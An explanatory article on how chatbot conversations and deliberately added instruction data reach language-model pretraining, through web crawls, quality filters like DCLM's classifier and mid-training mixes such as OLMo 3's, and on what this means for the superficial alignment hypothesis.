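# Instruction and chat data in pretraining: how far "base" language models are already instruction-tuned

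## What is a base model, and which claim depends on it?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, by far the longest stage of development, the model learns to make these predictions from a very large corpus, most of it from the web. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant that carries out requests. A base model has been through pretraining but not post-training, so it predicts text but nobody has yet trained it to be helpful. Researchers study base models to find out what pretraining does by itself, and they use them as the starting point for their own assistants.

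In practice, web corpora now contain conversations between people and chatbots, and some developers add questions with answers, or whole collections of example requests and responses, before pretraining officially ends. A base model may therefore have been trained on many examples of assistant behavior before anyone tunes it to be an assistant. This hardly matters for many uses, but it matters a great deal for the well-known claim that a small amount of tuning merely brings out an assistant that pretraining had already formed.

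### One question, two continuations

Take the question "What is the capital of France?" *Getting started with Llama 2 & 3*, a video lesson on the open models of the company Meta, puts it to two versions of the same model. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta tuned for conversation, gives the answer. Llama 2 7B, the base model, writes more questions, about the capitals of other countries. Nothing has gone wrong in the second case. The base model predicts what comes next in a document, and a document that opens with this question could easily be a quiz. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because the chat model received the question inside special instruction tags and the base model received it bare.)

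OpenAI had described the same behavior in GPT-3, its large 2020 model. Jan Leike, then a researcher there, told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that GPT-3 might well respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests like it, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. He explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model predicts the pattern the text would follow on a random webpage.

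A base model can still answer questions, because an answer is one plausible continuation and the surrounding text can make it the most likely one. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) lists, among the failings of the models it tested, that they asked new, nearly identical questions. It also reports that for one model, Luminous, whether the word "question" and a colon came before the question made a great difference.

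Developers usually make answering the default through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect example requests, each with a good response, and train the base model further on them. Each example goes into a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking, often with special tokens that serve no other purpose. Templates are arbitrary, and two chat models tuned from the same base model can use different ones. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts most open models, gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The template normally ends the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, even a chat model may continue the user's message. After tuning, the model still continues a document, but the document is now a transcript in which a reply comes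 next.

### One loss for both stages

The arithmetic makes the kinship plain. Write a text as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and let $p_\theta$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a token after seeing all the earlier ones. Both stages then minimise a loss of this form:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t w_t}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

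In pretraining, every weight $w_t$ equals 1. Suppose the text is our question followed by "Paris", and treat "Paris" as a single token. If the model gives this token a probability of 0.1, it contributes about 2.3 to the sum; at 0.9 it contributes about 0.1. Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce such terms.

SFT uses the same objective as pretraining, but normally sets $w_t$ to 0 for the tokens of the request and leaves it at 1 for the tokens of the response. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open tuning datasets, writes its loss this way. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes its tuning as the pretraining objective with the prompt masked out. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a critique of how researchers test base models, lists three ways instruction tuning differs from pretraining: the examples are pairs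 of request and response, a chat template frames them, and only the response counts towards the loss.

Developers can also include the request in the tuning loss. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes computing the loss on both the request and the response, except for the fixed tokens of the template. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) weights the two parts separately and tests 35 combinations on each of five base models with each of three tuning sets, 525 runs in all. The conventional weights are 0 for the request and 1 for the response, and setting both to 1 restores the pretraining loss. Across the fifteen pairings of model and dataset, the convention never had the best average score on the paper's five benchmarks, and the pretraining loss had it once. Training on the requests alone often improved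 instruction following over the base model, so the request terms that pretraining includes and SFT usually drops can help a model learn to follow instructions.

Suppose someone pastes a conversation with a chatbot into a blog post, and the post ends up in a pretraining corpus. Each token of the chatbot's reply adds the same term to the loss as it would in a tuning set, apart from overall scaling. The only other difference is that pretraining also adds terms for the user's words.

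A tuning set still differs from the blog post in amount and timing. It comes last and consists entirely of requests and responses, whereas the blog post is one page among a vast number. The content differs too, at least for older text. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks include wrong answers on purpose, to explain the mistake, and they found such passages in a pretraining corpus for the OLMo models. A base model that continues "Question: … Answer:" with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake is predicting such a textbook correctly. In a tuning set, every response is supposed to carry out the request. A pasted chatbot conversation is much closer to a tuning set in this respect, because the chatbot had itself been tuned.

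Chan and colleagues also write that template markers are not expected to have appeared anywhere in pretraining data. That reasonably describes how the stages are meant to work, but whether it holds for a given model depends on what is in its pretraining corpus.

### Where pretraining stops

The end of pretraining is often unclear because many developers now add a further phase there, called mid-training. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe it as a series of annealing-style phases in which developers refine the data, adjust the training schedule and lengthen the text the model can handle at once. Annealing means lowering the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards zero. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), developers commonly introduce high-quality data while the learning rate is falling fast.

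Accounts of mid-training differ on what counts as high-quality data. Chan and colleagues describe it as unlabelled text, typically from a domain such as mathematics or code. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "mid-training" has no standard definition. It also lists code and mathematics, but adds instruction-formatted data (requests with responses that carry them out), all blended with general pretraining text. Only the second description would lead a reader to expect that a base model has seen instruction data in mid-training.

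Papers differ on whether the base model comes before or after mid-training, a phase that can run to hundreds of billions of tokens. Chan and colleagues treat mid-training as the latter part of pretraining, which produces the base model. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a recipe for coding models that work through long tasks with tools, starts mid-training from a base model that has already converged. Here, "base model" means what a developer releases after mid-training and before any stage it calls post-training, and "stage-1 checkpoint" means the weights saved at the end of main pretraining.

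### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, its tuned version of GPT-3, and suggested that tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. OpenAI reasoned that tuning could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

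*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, meaning tuning a model to serve its users, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A pretrained model can produce quizzes, forum quarrels, encyclopaedia entries and helpful replies because its corpus contained all of them. On this view, a model learns that Paris is the capital of France, and even how to write a reply, during pretraining. Tuning then narrows the range of documents it produces to those in which a helpful reply follows the question.

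Zhou and colleagues drew a corollary: if the hypothesis is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough. They tuned a LLaMA model on 1,000 and took its strong showing as support for the hypothesis and a demonstration of the power of pretraining. But the corollary runs from the hypothesis to the small set, and the evidence has to travel the other way. Written out, with a step that usually stays unspoken, the return journey looks like this:

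1. Before tuning, the base model had had no training as an assistant.
2. A small tuning set, or a prompt alone, made it behave like one.
3. So little material cannot build the behaviour from nothing; it can only bring out what the model already had.
4. Therefore pretraining on ordinary text had supplied the behaviour.

Instruction data in the corpus removes premise 1, whereas most criticism of the hypothesis has focused on other problems. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes critics who show that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of further training, and who conclude that the hypothesis is incomplete. If the base model had already trained on thousands of conversations between users and assistants, the small set may only have continued SFT that began during pretraining.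 The experiment's result would still be valid, but it would show only that something before the small set supplied the behaviour. The conclusion about ordinary text might still be true, but the experiment would no longer support it.

Putting instruction data into pretraining does not contradict the hypothesis as worded. Whatever the model learns from that data is still learned "during pretraining", so the hypothesis becomes easier to satisfy and less interesting. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the vague wording with a measure that has a similar gap. They measure how short a program can be if it has access to a model's weights and must reach a given score on a task. A short program means that the weights already held most of what the task requires. The measure takes the weights as given, so the result would be the same whether the ability came from encyclopaedias or chat logs.

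### Three meanings of "base"

Whether premise 1 holds also depends on what "base" is supposed to rule out, and people use the word in at least three ways.

Under the strictest definition, a base model has seen no request-and-response text. No model trained on the open web has ever met this definition. *CCQA* (Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2021) extracted about 130 million question-and-answer pairs, 55 million of them unique, from 13 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most open corpora derive. The snapshots date from May 2020 to May 2021, and nearly 8% of the data came from the Stack Exchange forums. *MFAQ* (2021) collected 155 million pairs from pages of frequently asked questions. Both datasets predate ChatGPT, and both relied on labels that site owners had added for search engines, so they missed any page without such labels.

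A page in the archive may not survive the cleaning that developers do before training, but plenty of this material does. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, including question-and-answer forums and tutorials. They also note that developers commonly add selected sites, such as Stack Overflow, to the crawl data. Some of this text is very close to what an assistant writes. Zhou and colleagues took 600 of their 1,000 examples from Stack Exchange and wikiHow because answers there already largely match the behaviour of a helpful AI agent.

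If premise 1 required a base model in this strict sense, the inference would have been unsound from the start. Its defenders can fairly reply that people have always asked each other questions in writing, and that such exchanges are part of the ordinary text whose power they want to demonstrate. They must then use "base" in a narrower sense, in which the corpus may contain human questions and answers but no text written by chatbots and no instruction data that the developer added on purpose. The inference needs a clean baseline, which is a model whose data is known to meet this condition.

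The third meaning, the label on a released model, is a weaker claim. It means only that the developer has added no instruction data after the point it chose as the boundary between pretraining and post-training. A developer can train on an entire SFT dataset in the last days of mid-training and still correctly call the result a base model in this sense.

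## How does chatbot text get into web crawls?

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people wrote nearly all of the questions and answers on the web. Crawlers found them on company FAQ pages, Stack Exchange, hobby forums, and homework and exam help sites. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French and English models, traced part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, to an exam-practice site that publishes electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations. People also ask for simple explanations on Reddit's r/ExplainLikeImFive forum.

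A base model can learn from FAQ pages, forum threads and homework sites that an answer follows a question, but these pages contain much less of what an assistant does. On an FAQ page, the same person writes the questions and the answers, all about one product or service. A forum thread may have six replies, including a joke and a complaint that the question has been asked before. Homework sites often give just the result. People online also seldom tell a stranger to write something like a cover letter and receive it moments later. In an assistant transcript, a single respondent takes requests on any subject, carries them out in full, stays courteous throughout, and calls itself an AI when the user asks.

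### New sources since late 2022

The most direct new source is chatbot conversations posted online. Users paste exchanges with ChatGPT into blog posts and forum threads, and sites such as ShareGPT have published them in large numbers. These pages contain full chat data, with each request followed by its response.

Chatbot text can also reach the web through public tuning datasets such as OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and responses, which people can copy into tutorials and code repositories. Model developers often add code repositories to their crawl data. For example, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested the mixing ratios of Llama 1, in which a third of the text comes from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, the preprint server arXiv and the code host GitHub.

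Whether a tuning dataset survives the cleaning of a web crawl can depend on how it is formatted. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. One of its filters drops any document that contains a curly bracket, and JSON, a common file format for tuning data, puts every record in curly brackets. The same text laid out as a readable conversation has no brackets and passes this filter. Other filters remove pages where few lines end in punctuation or where most lines are very short, and a chatbot's long, complete sentences should pass both easily. None of FineWeb's filters checks whether a machine wrote the text.

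People also use chatbots to write articles, product descriptions and advice pages, and they publish the response without the request. These pages are not instruction data because the request is missing, although a headline such as "How to remove a wine stain" comes close to one. They are still chatbot output, so a model trained on them cannot serve as a clean baseline.

### How much of the web is machine-written

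Estimates of how much web text is AI-written depend heavily on which pages are counted. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used a detector, Open Pangram, to check almost half a million English-language pages from five years of Common Crawl. The Next Web (2026) reported that roughly 10% of pages in a random sample of 10,000 from July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center put the figure at over a third.

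The lower figure describes the pages a crawler collects, many of which are old, while the higher one describes new writing. The higher figure is also less certain, because only 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web. It is, however, consistent with the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues (2026) derived from Internet Archive data. The share is higher still for articles alone. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), the firm Graphite ran another detector, Surfer, on 65,000 Common Crawl URLs and found that machine-written articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024. The two then stayed roughly level until the report in October 2025.

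All of these counts inherit the errors of a detector. If $p$ is the true share of machine-written pages, $s$ the fraction of them that the detector catches, and $f$ the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake, then the share it flags is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $s$ is 60% and $f$ is 1%. If a detector flags 10% of a crawl, the true share of machine-written pages is about 15%. When machine-written pages are rare, the true share is instead lower than the flagged share, because most of the flagged pages are false positives.

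*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses a more elaborate correction based on a Bayesian model that accounts for false positives, false negatives and the make-up of the sample. It estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. Its estimate for the years before commercial chatbots is low, as it should be, while the uncorrected output of Open Pangram is substantially higher.

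The two estimates, a tenth and a quarter, differ widely even though they were made only a month apart and partly with the same detector. Sampling error on Pew's 10,000 pages is only about 0.6 percentage points either way. The higher estimate explicitly includes pages that a model only edited, and it allows for machine-written pages that the detector missed. Either difference could account for part of the gap. Both estimates are far below a forecast that Axios attributes to a 2022 Europol report, that 90% of online content would come from AI by 2026.

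Chatbot text is also unevenly spread across domains. Pew found signs of AI authorship on around one in ten .com pages in 2026, 4.6% of .org pages, and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A corpus built only from university and government sites would contain much less of it, but general web corpora draw on all of these domains. None of these studies separates pasted conversations from articles.

### Seven expressions in FineWeb

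Word choice is a rougher measure of chatbot text, but it can also be applied to older crawls. Hugging Face's web report *FineWeb* counts seven expressions that ChatGPT commonly uses: "certainly!", "delve", "dive into", "intertwined", "rich tapestry", "it's important to note" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed about constant up to the 2023-14 snapshot, from spring 2023, and then rose steeply.

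The team chose this proxy because it knew of no foolproof detector, and it acknowledges that people use these expressions too and that much of what ChatGPT writes contains none of them. The count can therefore show change over time but not the share of text that chatbots wrote. The expressions also point to different kinds of page. "Rich tapestry" is common in chatbot prose and could appear in any article. "Certainly!" typically opens a reply, and few people would write "as a large language model" about themselves, so these two are better evidence of pasted conversations, or of articles that somebody posted without reading.

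Hugging Face trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens from each of the 96 web crawl snapshots, and averaged their benchmark scores over the last three checkpoints of each run. Some snapshots produced far worse models than others, and the last few produced notably good ones. The team checked whether benchmark contamination or changes in the most common web addresses could explain the differences, but found no conclusive answer. It then asked whether chatbot text might explain the strong recent results.

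The phrase counts do not establish that chatbot text raised the scores, as Hugging Face acknowledges. Both rose over the same period, but other things on the web changed too. The team concludes only that the new text does not seem to do drastic harm in small training runs, and leaves open whether this holds for much larger ones. The benchmarks in the FineWeb paper, such as HellaSwag and MMLU, test knowledge and common sense, so a model could have picked up a good deal of assistant behaviour from the recent snapshots without any effect on these scores.

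### One part in ten thousand

A very small share of a pretraining corpus is a lot of text. Suppose that 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token corpus consists of conversations with chatbots:

$$10^{13} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{9}$$

That is 1 billion tokens, about the size of a large SFT dataset. If each conversation is 1,000 tokens long, that makes a million conversations, a thousand times the number of examples Zhou and colleagues used to tune LLaMA in *LIMA*.

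The 0.01% figure is an assumption. Published estimates of machine-written text reach a thousand times this share or more, but most of that text is of unknown kind, and conversations may be a tiny part of it. The comparison with SFT also considers only the amount of data. These conversations are scattered among ten thousand times as much other text, so they may have less effect per token than the examples in a tuning set. Still, any argument that a thousand examples could not have created a behaviour from nothing must account for the possibility that the model had already been trained on a million.

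### What quality filters do to the share

Developers discard most of a crawl before they train on it, and their filters keep some kinds of page more often than others. If one kind makes up a share $a$ of the raw crawl, and a filter keeps a fraction $k$ of all text and a fraction $r$ of that kind, its share afterwards is $a\,r/k$. A filter that keeps the top tenth of text can therefore multiply the share of a favoured kind by up to ten, which would turn the 0.01% into 0.1%.

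Some widely used filters favour text that resembles an assistant's answers. The main example comes from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project in which Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing pretraining data while holding the training recipe fixed. Their best filter is a fastText classifier, a small, fast program that scores a document by its words and pairs of words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were negative examples drawn at random from ordinary cleaned web text, and the other half were positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5 and high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive. The classifier in effect measures how much a page reads like a response to a request, and Li and colleagues kept the 10% of documents that scored highest.

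The instruction-based classifier selected better training text than classifiers trained on conventional reference text. The comparison used models of 7 billion parameters, scored on CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which random guessing gives 0 and a perfect performance 100. The model trained on the instruction-based classifier's selection scored 41.0. The score was 37.5 with a classifier trained on the kind of reference text that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 (Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users linked to), and 35.7 with one trained on Wikipedia alone. The 3.5-point gain over the best conventional choice gave others a strong reason to copy the method. *GneissWeb* (2025), a later corpus, reuses the classifier and adds a second one trained on synthetic data and pages that a language model had rated as educational.

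DCLM's corpus draws only on Common Crawl data from before 2023, so it could include at most about a month of the web after ChatGPT's release. Li and colleagues used the OpenHermes examples only to train the filter and did not add them to the selected web text. The filter must therefore have raised the share of human writing that resembles a chatbot's. If the same classifier were applied to a crawl from 2025, it would also have actual chatbot text to select from.

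Li and colleagues asked whether such a selection would eliminate the benefit of later instruction tuning, and found that it did not. After tuning on public datasets, their larger 7B model scored 16.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies. This was close to the 17.1 scored by Mistral's tuned 7B model. The result does not show how much instruction tuning the model needed, which is the relevant question for small tuning sets.

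The classifier's preference works against other kinds of text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilds the classifier with the same sources and finds that many of the documents it gives no chance of being high quality are well-formed and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to rate news articles, and other text without a question-and-answer form, as poor.

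Filters that use a chat model's ratings as the standard have a different bias, toward Wikipedia-style writing. To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept pages that scored 3 or more. This removed 92% of FineWeb. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had another chat model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar classifiers rose more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and a little over 7% of the pages failed the usual threshold in their original form but passed it after rewriting.

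So a language model can rewrite a page to meet a quality threshold without adding any information. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment does not show that ordinary chatbot prose gets the same advantage, because they asked for an encyclopaedic style and had no human rewriters for comparison. But chatbots' default prose is similarly tidy and explanatory.

Godey and colleagues tested such filters with benchmark questions. They wrote out 35 items as separate documents, each with its question, any answer choices and a solution, mixed them with 99,965 pages from FineWeb, and ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put all 25 items from MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that top 5%, the share of such items would grow about twentyfold, which is the formula above with $r = 1$ and $k = 0.05$. At DCLM's own cut-off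 of 10%, the factor would be ten. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the items high, though less consistently. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, trained on a chat model's ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not noticeably favour them, so a filter can rely on a chat model's judgement without having this preference.

Godey and colleagues were studying benchmark contamination, which is a separate problem from the presence of instruction data. Still, their benchmark items can stand in for any page with a short question, a direct answer and a little reasoning, and they think the DCLM classifier scores this form highly. They did not put any chatbot conversations in the haystack, so $r$ for those can only be guessed. It is probably not low, because the classifier's examples of high-quality text included synthetic instruction data.

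They also searched the training data of two generations of OLMo, a family of models with public corpora. About 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in the data of OLMo 2, which includes the DCLM corpus, compared with 1% for OLMo 1. This search is crude because it catches generic questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?" and misses reformatted ones. The two corpora may also differ in more than their filters. Leakage doesn't seem to explain DCLM's scores, since the model's MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 when Li and colleagues removed the MMLU questions they could detect and retrained it.

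### A developer's account, and models that name the wrong maker

At least one major developer has reported finding chatbot answers in its own crawl. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the peer-reviewed paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, discusses the data used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model on which the reasoning model was built. DeepSeek observed that some web pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and accepts that the base model may have gained knowledge from those models indirectly. The company says it did not deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI during the cooldown, the final phase of pretraining, and that all data in that phase was naturally occurring text from web crawls.

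The denial and the admission are compatible, because by then web crawls naturally contained chatbot answers. DeepSeek doesn't report how many such pages were in the corpus or what share of the tokens they made up, and outsiders cannot inspect it, so the effect could be anything from trivial to large. But by DeepSeek's own account, DeepSeek-V3-Base is not a clean baseline, even if nobody at the company added any instruction data.

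For models whose developers say less, people often point to cases where an assistant names the wrong company as its maker. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) classifies this error as a kind of identity confusion, along with others such as claiming another model's abilities or citing its documentation. *Just Ask* (2026) found the wrong company named by 11 of 41 models. Five of the 11 named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. In *STEMMA* (2026), which uses adversarial prompts to unsettle a model's account of itself, the models that named another company mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

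A model trained on thousands of ChatGPT replies in which the assistant says that OpenAI made it might well repeat that claim. But these studies give only weak evidence about web crawls. *Just Ask* attributes the errors to tuning data from the prominent laboratories, and a developer that tunes its assistant on another company's outputs could produce the same error even if the base model's pretraining data contained no chatbot text. Some wrong names probably don't come from another chatbot's text at all. Baidu's ERNIE, for example, gave its maker as "OpenCore AI", which looks more like an invention. Asking a base model who made it, before any SFT, would at least rule out the developer's official tuning set as the source.

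## What instruction data do developers add at the end of pretraining?

Many developers deliberately add instruction data to pretraining, usually in mid-training, in addition to the chatbot text that web crawls bring in. Some take this instruction data from collections built for SFT. The best documented case is OLMo 3, whose developers trained it on about 1.45 million examples from one such collection before releasing it as a base model.

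### Why late data has a large effect

The learning rate is high for most of pretraining, and developers bring it down near the end. Many now follow the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which goes back to *MiniCPM* (2024), a report on a family of small models. If the rate reaches its maximum after $W$ steps and starts to fall at step $S$, the rate at step $s$ is

$$\eta(s) = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, s/W & \text{if } s < W \\ \eta_{\max} & \text{if } W \le s < S \\ \eta_{\max} \times 0.5^{(s-S)/T} & \text{if } s \ge S \end{cases}$$

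MiniCPM's stable stage covered about 1 trillion tokens. After that, its developers set $T$ to 5,000 steps, so the learning rate halved about every 20 billion tokens. Other developers lower the rate differently. *MiniLingua* (2025), on a small model for European languages, describes a linear decrease to zero over the last 10% of training.

This schedule makes it easy to change the data late in training. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually through the whole run, so a developer has to know in advance when the run will end. *IMU-1* (2026) points out that with a stable phase, a developer can continue training a saved checkpoint on new data before lowering the rate, without retraining from scratch. In that report's comparison, lowering the rate over the last 20% of training reached the same training loss as the cosine schedule, 3.125, while never lowering it gave a loss of 3.188.

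It may seem odd that data should have a large effect just when the steps get smaller. The explanation lies in how little comes afterwards. As a toy model, suppose each step moves one number inside the model a fraction $h_t$ of the way towards the value that the current batch favours, and that $h_t$ is proportional to the learning rate. The batch at step $t$ then contributes to the final value with a weight of

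$$w_t = h_t \prod_{u>t} (1-h_u).$$

The product is the fraction of the contribution that remains after all the later steps. Suppose $h$ stays at 0.001 for 250,000 steps and then falls linearly to zero over another 5,000. The values of $h$ in the last 5,000 steps add up to 2.5, so these steps have a combined weight of about $1 - e^{-2.5}$, or 92%, in the final value, although they are only about 2% of training.

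The weight of the final phase depends on how fast the number moves. If $h$ is a hundred times smaller throughout, that weight is only 2.5%. A real network probably has some parts that move quickly and others that move slowly, along with interactions that the toy model leaves out. That mix would help to explain how a short final phase can change the way a model responds without erasing what it learned before.

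Developers find the balance by trial. Reflection, a company that publishes open-weight models, let the learning rate fall almost to zero in pretraining and then raised it again for mid-training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it tried several maximum rates and chose 5% of the pretraining maximum as the best compromise between learning the new data and retaining the old. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, cite earlier studies that found that models memorise text most strongly near the end of training, so they concentrated on the mid-training data when they removed benchmark questions.

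The mix narrows at the same time. A dataset of 1 billion tokens makes up less than 0.02% of a 6-trillion-token corpus, but 1% of a 100-billion-token mid-training mix. MiniLingua's developers raised the share of high-quality data to 30% for the last phase and credited the change with the sharp drop in loss that followed. It probably explains only part of the drop, since the IMU-1 comparison suggests that a falling learning rate lowers the loss by itself.

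The fall in the learning rate also has a drawback. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models trained at a learning rate that never fell with the best of the models whose rate did fall. At the two model sizes tested, the models without a fall scored 1.7 and 0.8 points lower on average before SFT. After SFT on Tulu 3, a public collection of requests and responses, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. These small differences suggest that the fall fits a model more closely to its late data and leaves it slightly less able to learn from later training. They also complicate comparing a stage-1 checkpoint with the finished base model, because the two may differ in learning rate as well as in data.

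### SFT data before SFT

MiniCPM's developers introduced SFT data in the final phase of pretraining. As the learning rate fell, they trained on a mixture of ordinary pretraining data and what they call high-quality SFT data. They then ran a separate SFT stage of about 6 billion tokens, starting at the learning rate where the previous stage had ended. This stage used similar SFT data, so the main change was the removal of the ordinary pretraining data.

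The developers found that they still needed this separate SFT stage, so the instruction data added while the learning rate was falling had not produced a finished assistant. The *MiniCPM* report counts SFT as one of three stages in training the "MiniCPM base model", though most developers use "base" more narrowly.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a more useful comparison for learning what such data does. The developers trained two versions of a 1.9-billion-parameter model, designed to differ only in whether their training included instruction data. Index-1.9B-Pure was trained only on natural text throughout, while Index-1.9B was also trained on some instruction data during a 400-billion-token phase in which the learning rate fell. Because of its plain name, someone who downloaded Index-1.9B without reading the report could easily mistake it for the more ordinary base model.

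### OLMo 3's 100 billion tokens

OLMo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the models. Main pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly natural text. Mid-training added 100 billion tokens, and a last phase of 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model, taught it to handle long documents. Ettinger and colleagues list 24 sources in the mid-training mix, which come to these totals when grouped by kind:

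| Kind of text | Share of tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.5% | 25 million |
| Code | 20.0% | 28 million |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% | 35 million |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% | 128 million |
| Thinking traces | 8.3% | 3.3 million |
| Flan | 5.0% | 14.8 million |
| Tulu 3 SFT data | 1.1% | 1.45 million |

Tulu 3's developers assembled its SFT data to turn base models into assistants. Ettinger and colleagues sampled from an enlarged version that includes examples left out of the published set. Flan is an older collection that uses templates to turn items from existing benchmarks into instructions, and OLMo 2's developers had already used part of it in mid-training. The thinking traces are problems with long, written-out reasoning that leads to an answer. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini produced much of this reasoning. Language models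 also wrote the questions and answers, from sources such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia passages.

Ettinger and colleagues write that they included instruction data "to prime models for instruction-tuning", and that they did so more intentionally than in OLMo 2.

The Tulu 3 data makes up only 1.1% of tokens, but its 1.45 million documents are 1,450 times the number of examples that Zhou and colleagues used in *LIMA*. It contains about 1.1 billion tokens, close to the billion tokens of chatbot conversation in the hypothetical crawl, but concentrated in a phase less than 2% as long as main pretraining.

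Tulu 3 is only the most obvious example. The documents in the last four rows of the table all pair a question or task with a response, and they make up 28% of the tokens. They make up over 60% of the documents because the question-and-answer items are so short. The 101 million items made from Reddit threads average fewer than 60 tokens each. Not all of these documents should count as chat data, since a multiple-choice question with its answer is very different from a conversation with an assistant. But they do teach a model to follow a question with an answer, which the base model in the "capital of France" example failed to do.

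To choose the mix, Ettinger and colleagues usually tested a candidate dataset by continuing training on 5 billion tokens from it and 5 billion tokens of web text. They compared the resulting model with one whose training continued on 10 billion tokens of web text only. They included promising datasets in full trial runs of 100 billion tokens, then put the models from these runs through SFT to check whether the improvements carried over. Between the first and fifth rounds of trials, the average score after SFT rose from 35.2 to 37.3.

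The developers thus chose OLMo 3's mid-training data partly so that the model would do well after tuning. If someone tunes the base model on a thousand examples and gets a good assistant, the result is partly due to that choice of data.

### What the two tests on OLMo 3 found

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the data meant to prepare a model for post-training also helped the base model itself. They ran mid-training on an intermediate version of the mix with and without the instruction data and thinking traces, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The model trained on the complete mix averaged 50.7 on their base-model benchmarks, against 48.8 for the other, and scored higher in every group of tasks. Mathematics scores rose most, from 43.1 to 48.7, while scores on multiple-choice science and technology questions rose from 63.6 to 64.9.

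Because the run removed both kinds of data together, it can't show what instruction data does alone. The large gain in mathematics probably came more from the thinking traces. In a separate, smaller trial, adding two of the new reasoning datasets raised the GSM8K score from 18.4 to 26.8 and the score on Minerva, a harder mathematics test, from 6.3 to 13.6. The MMLU score fell slightly, so the traces may explain little of the improvement on multiple-choice questions in the main test, and the instruction data may explain more of it.

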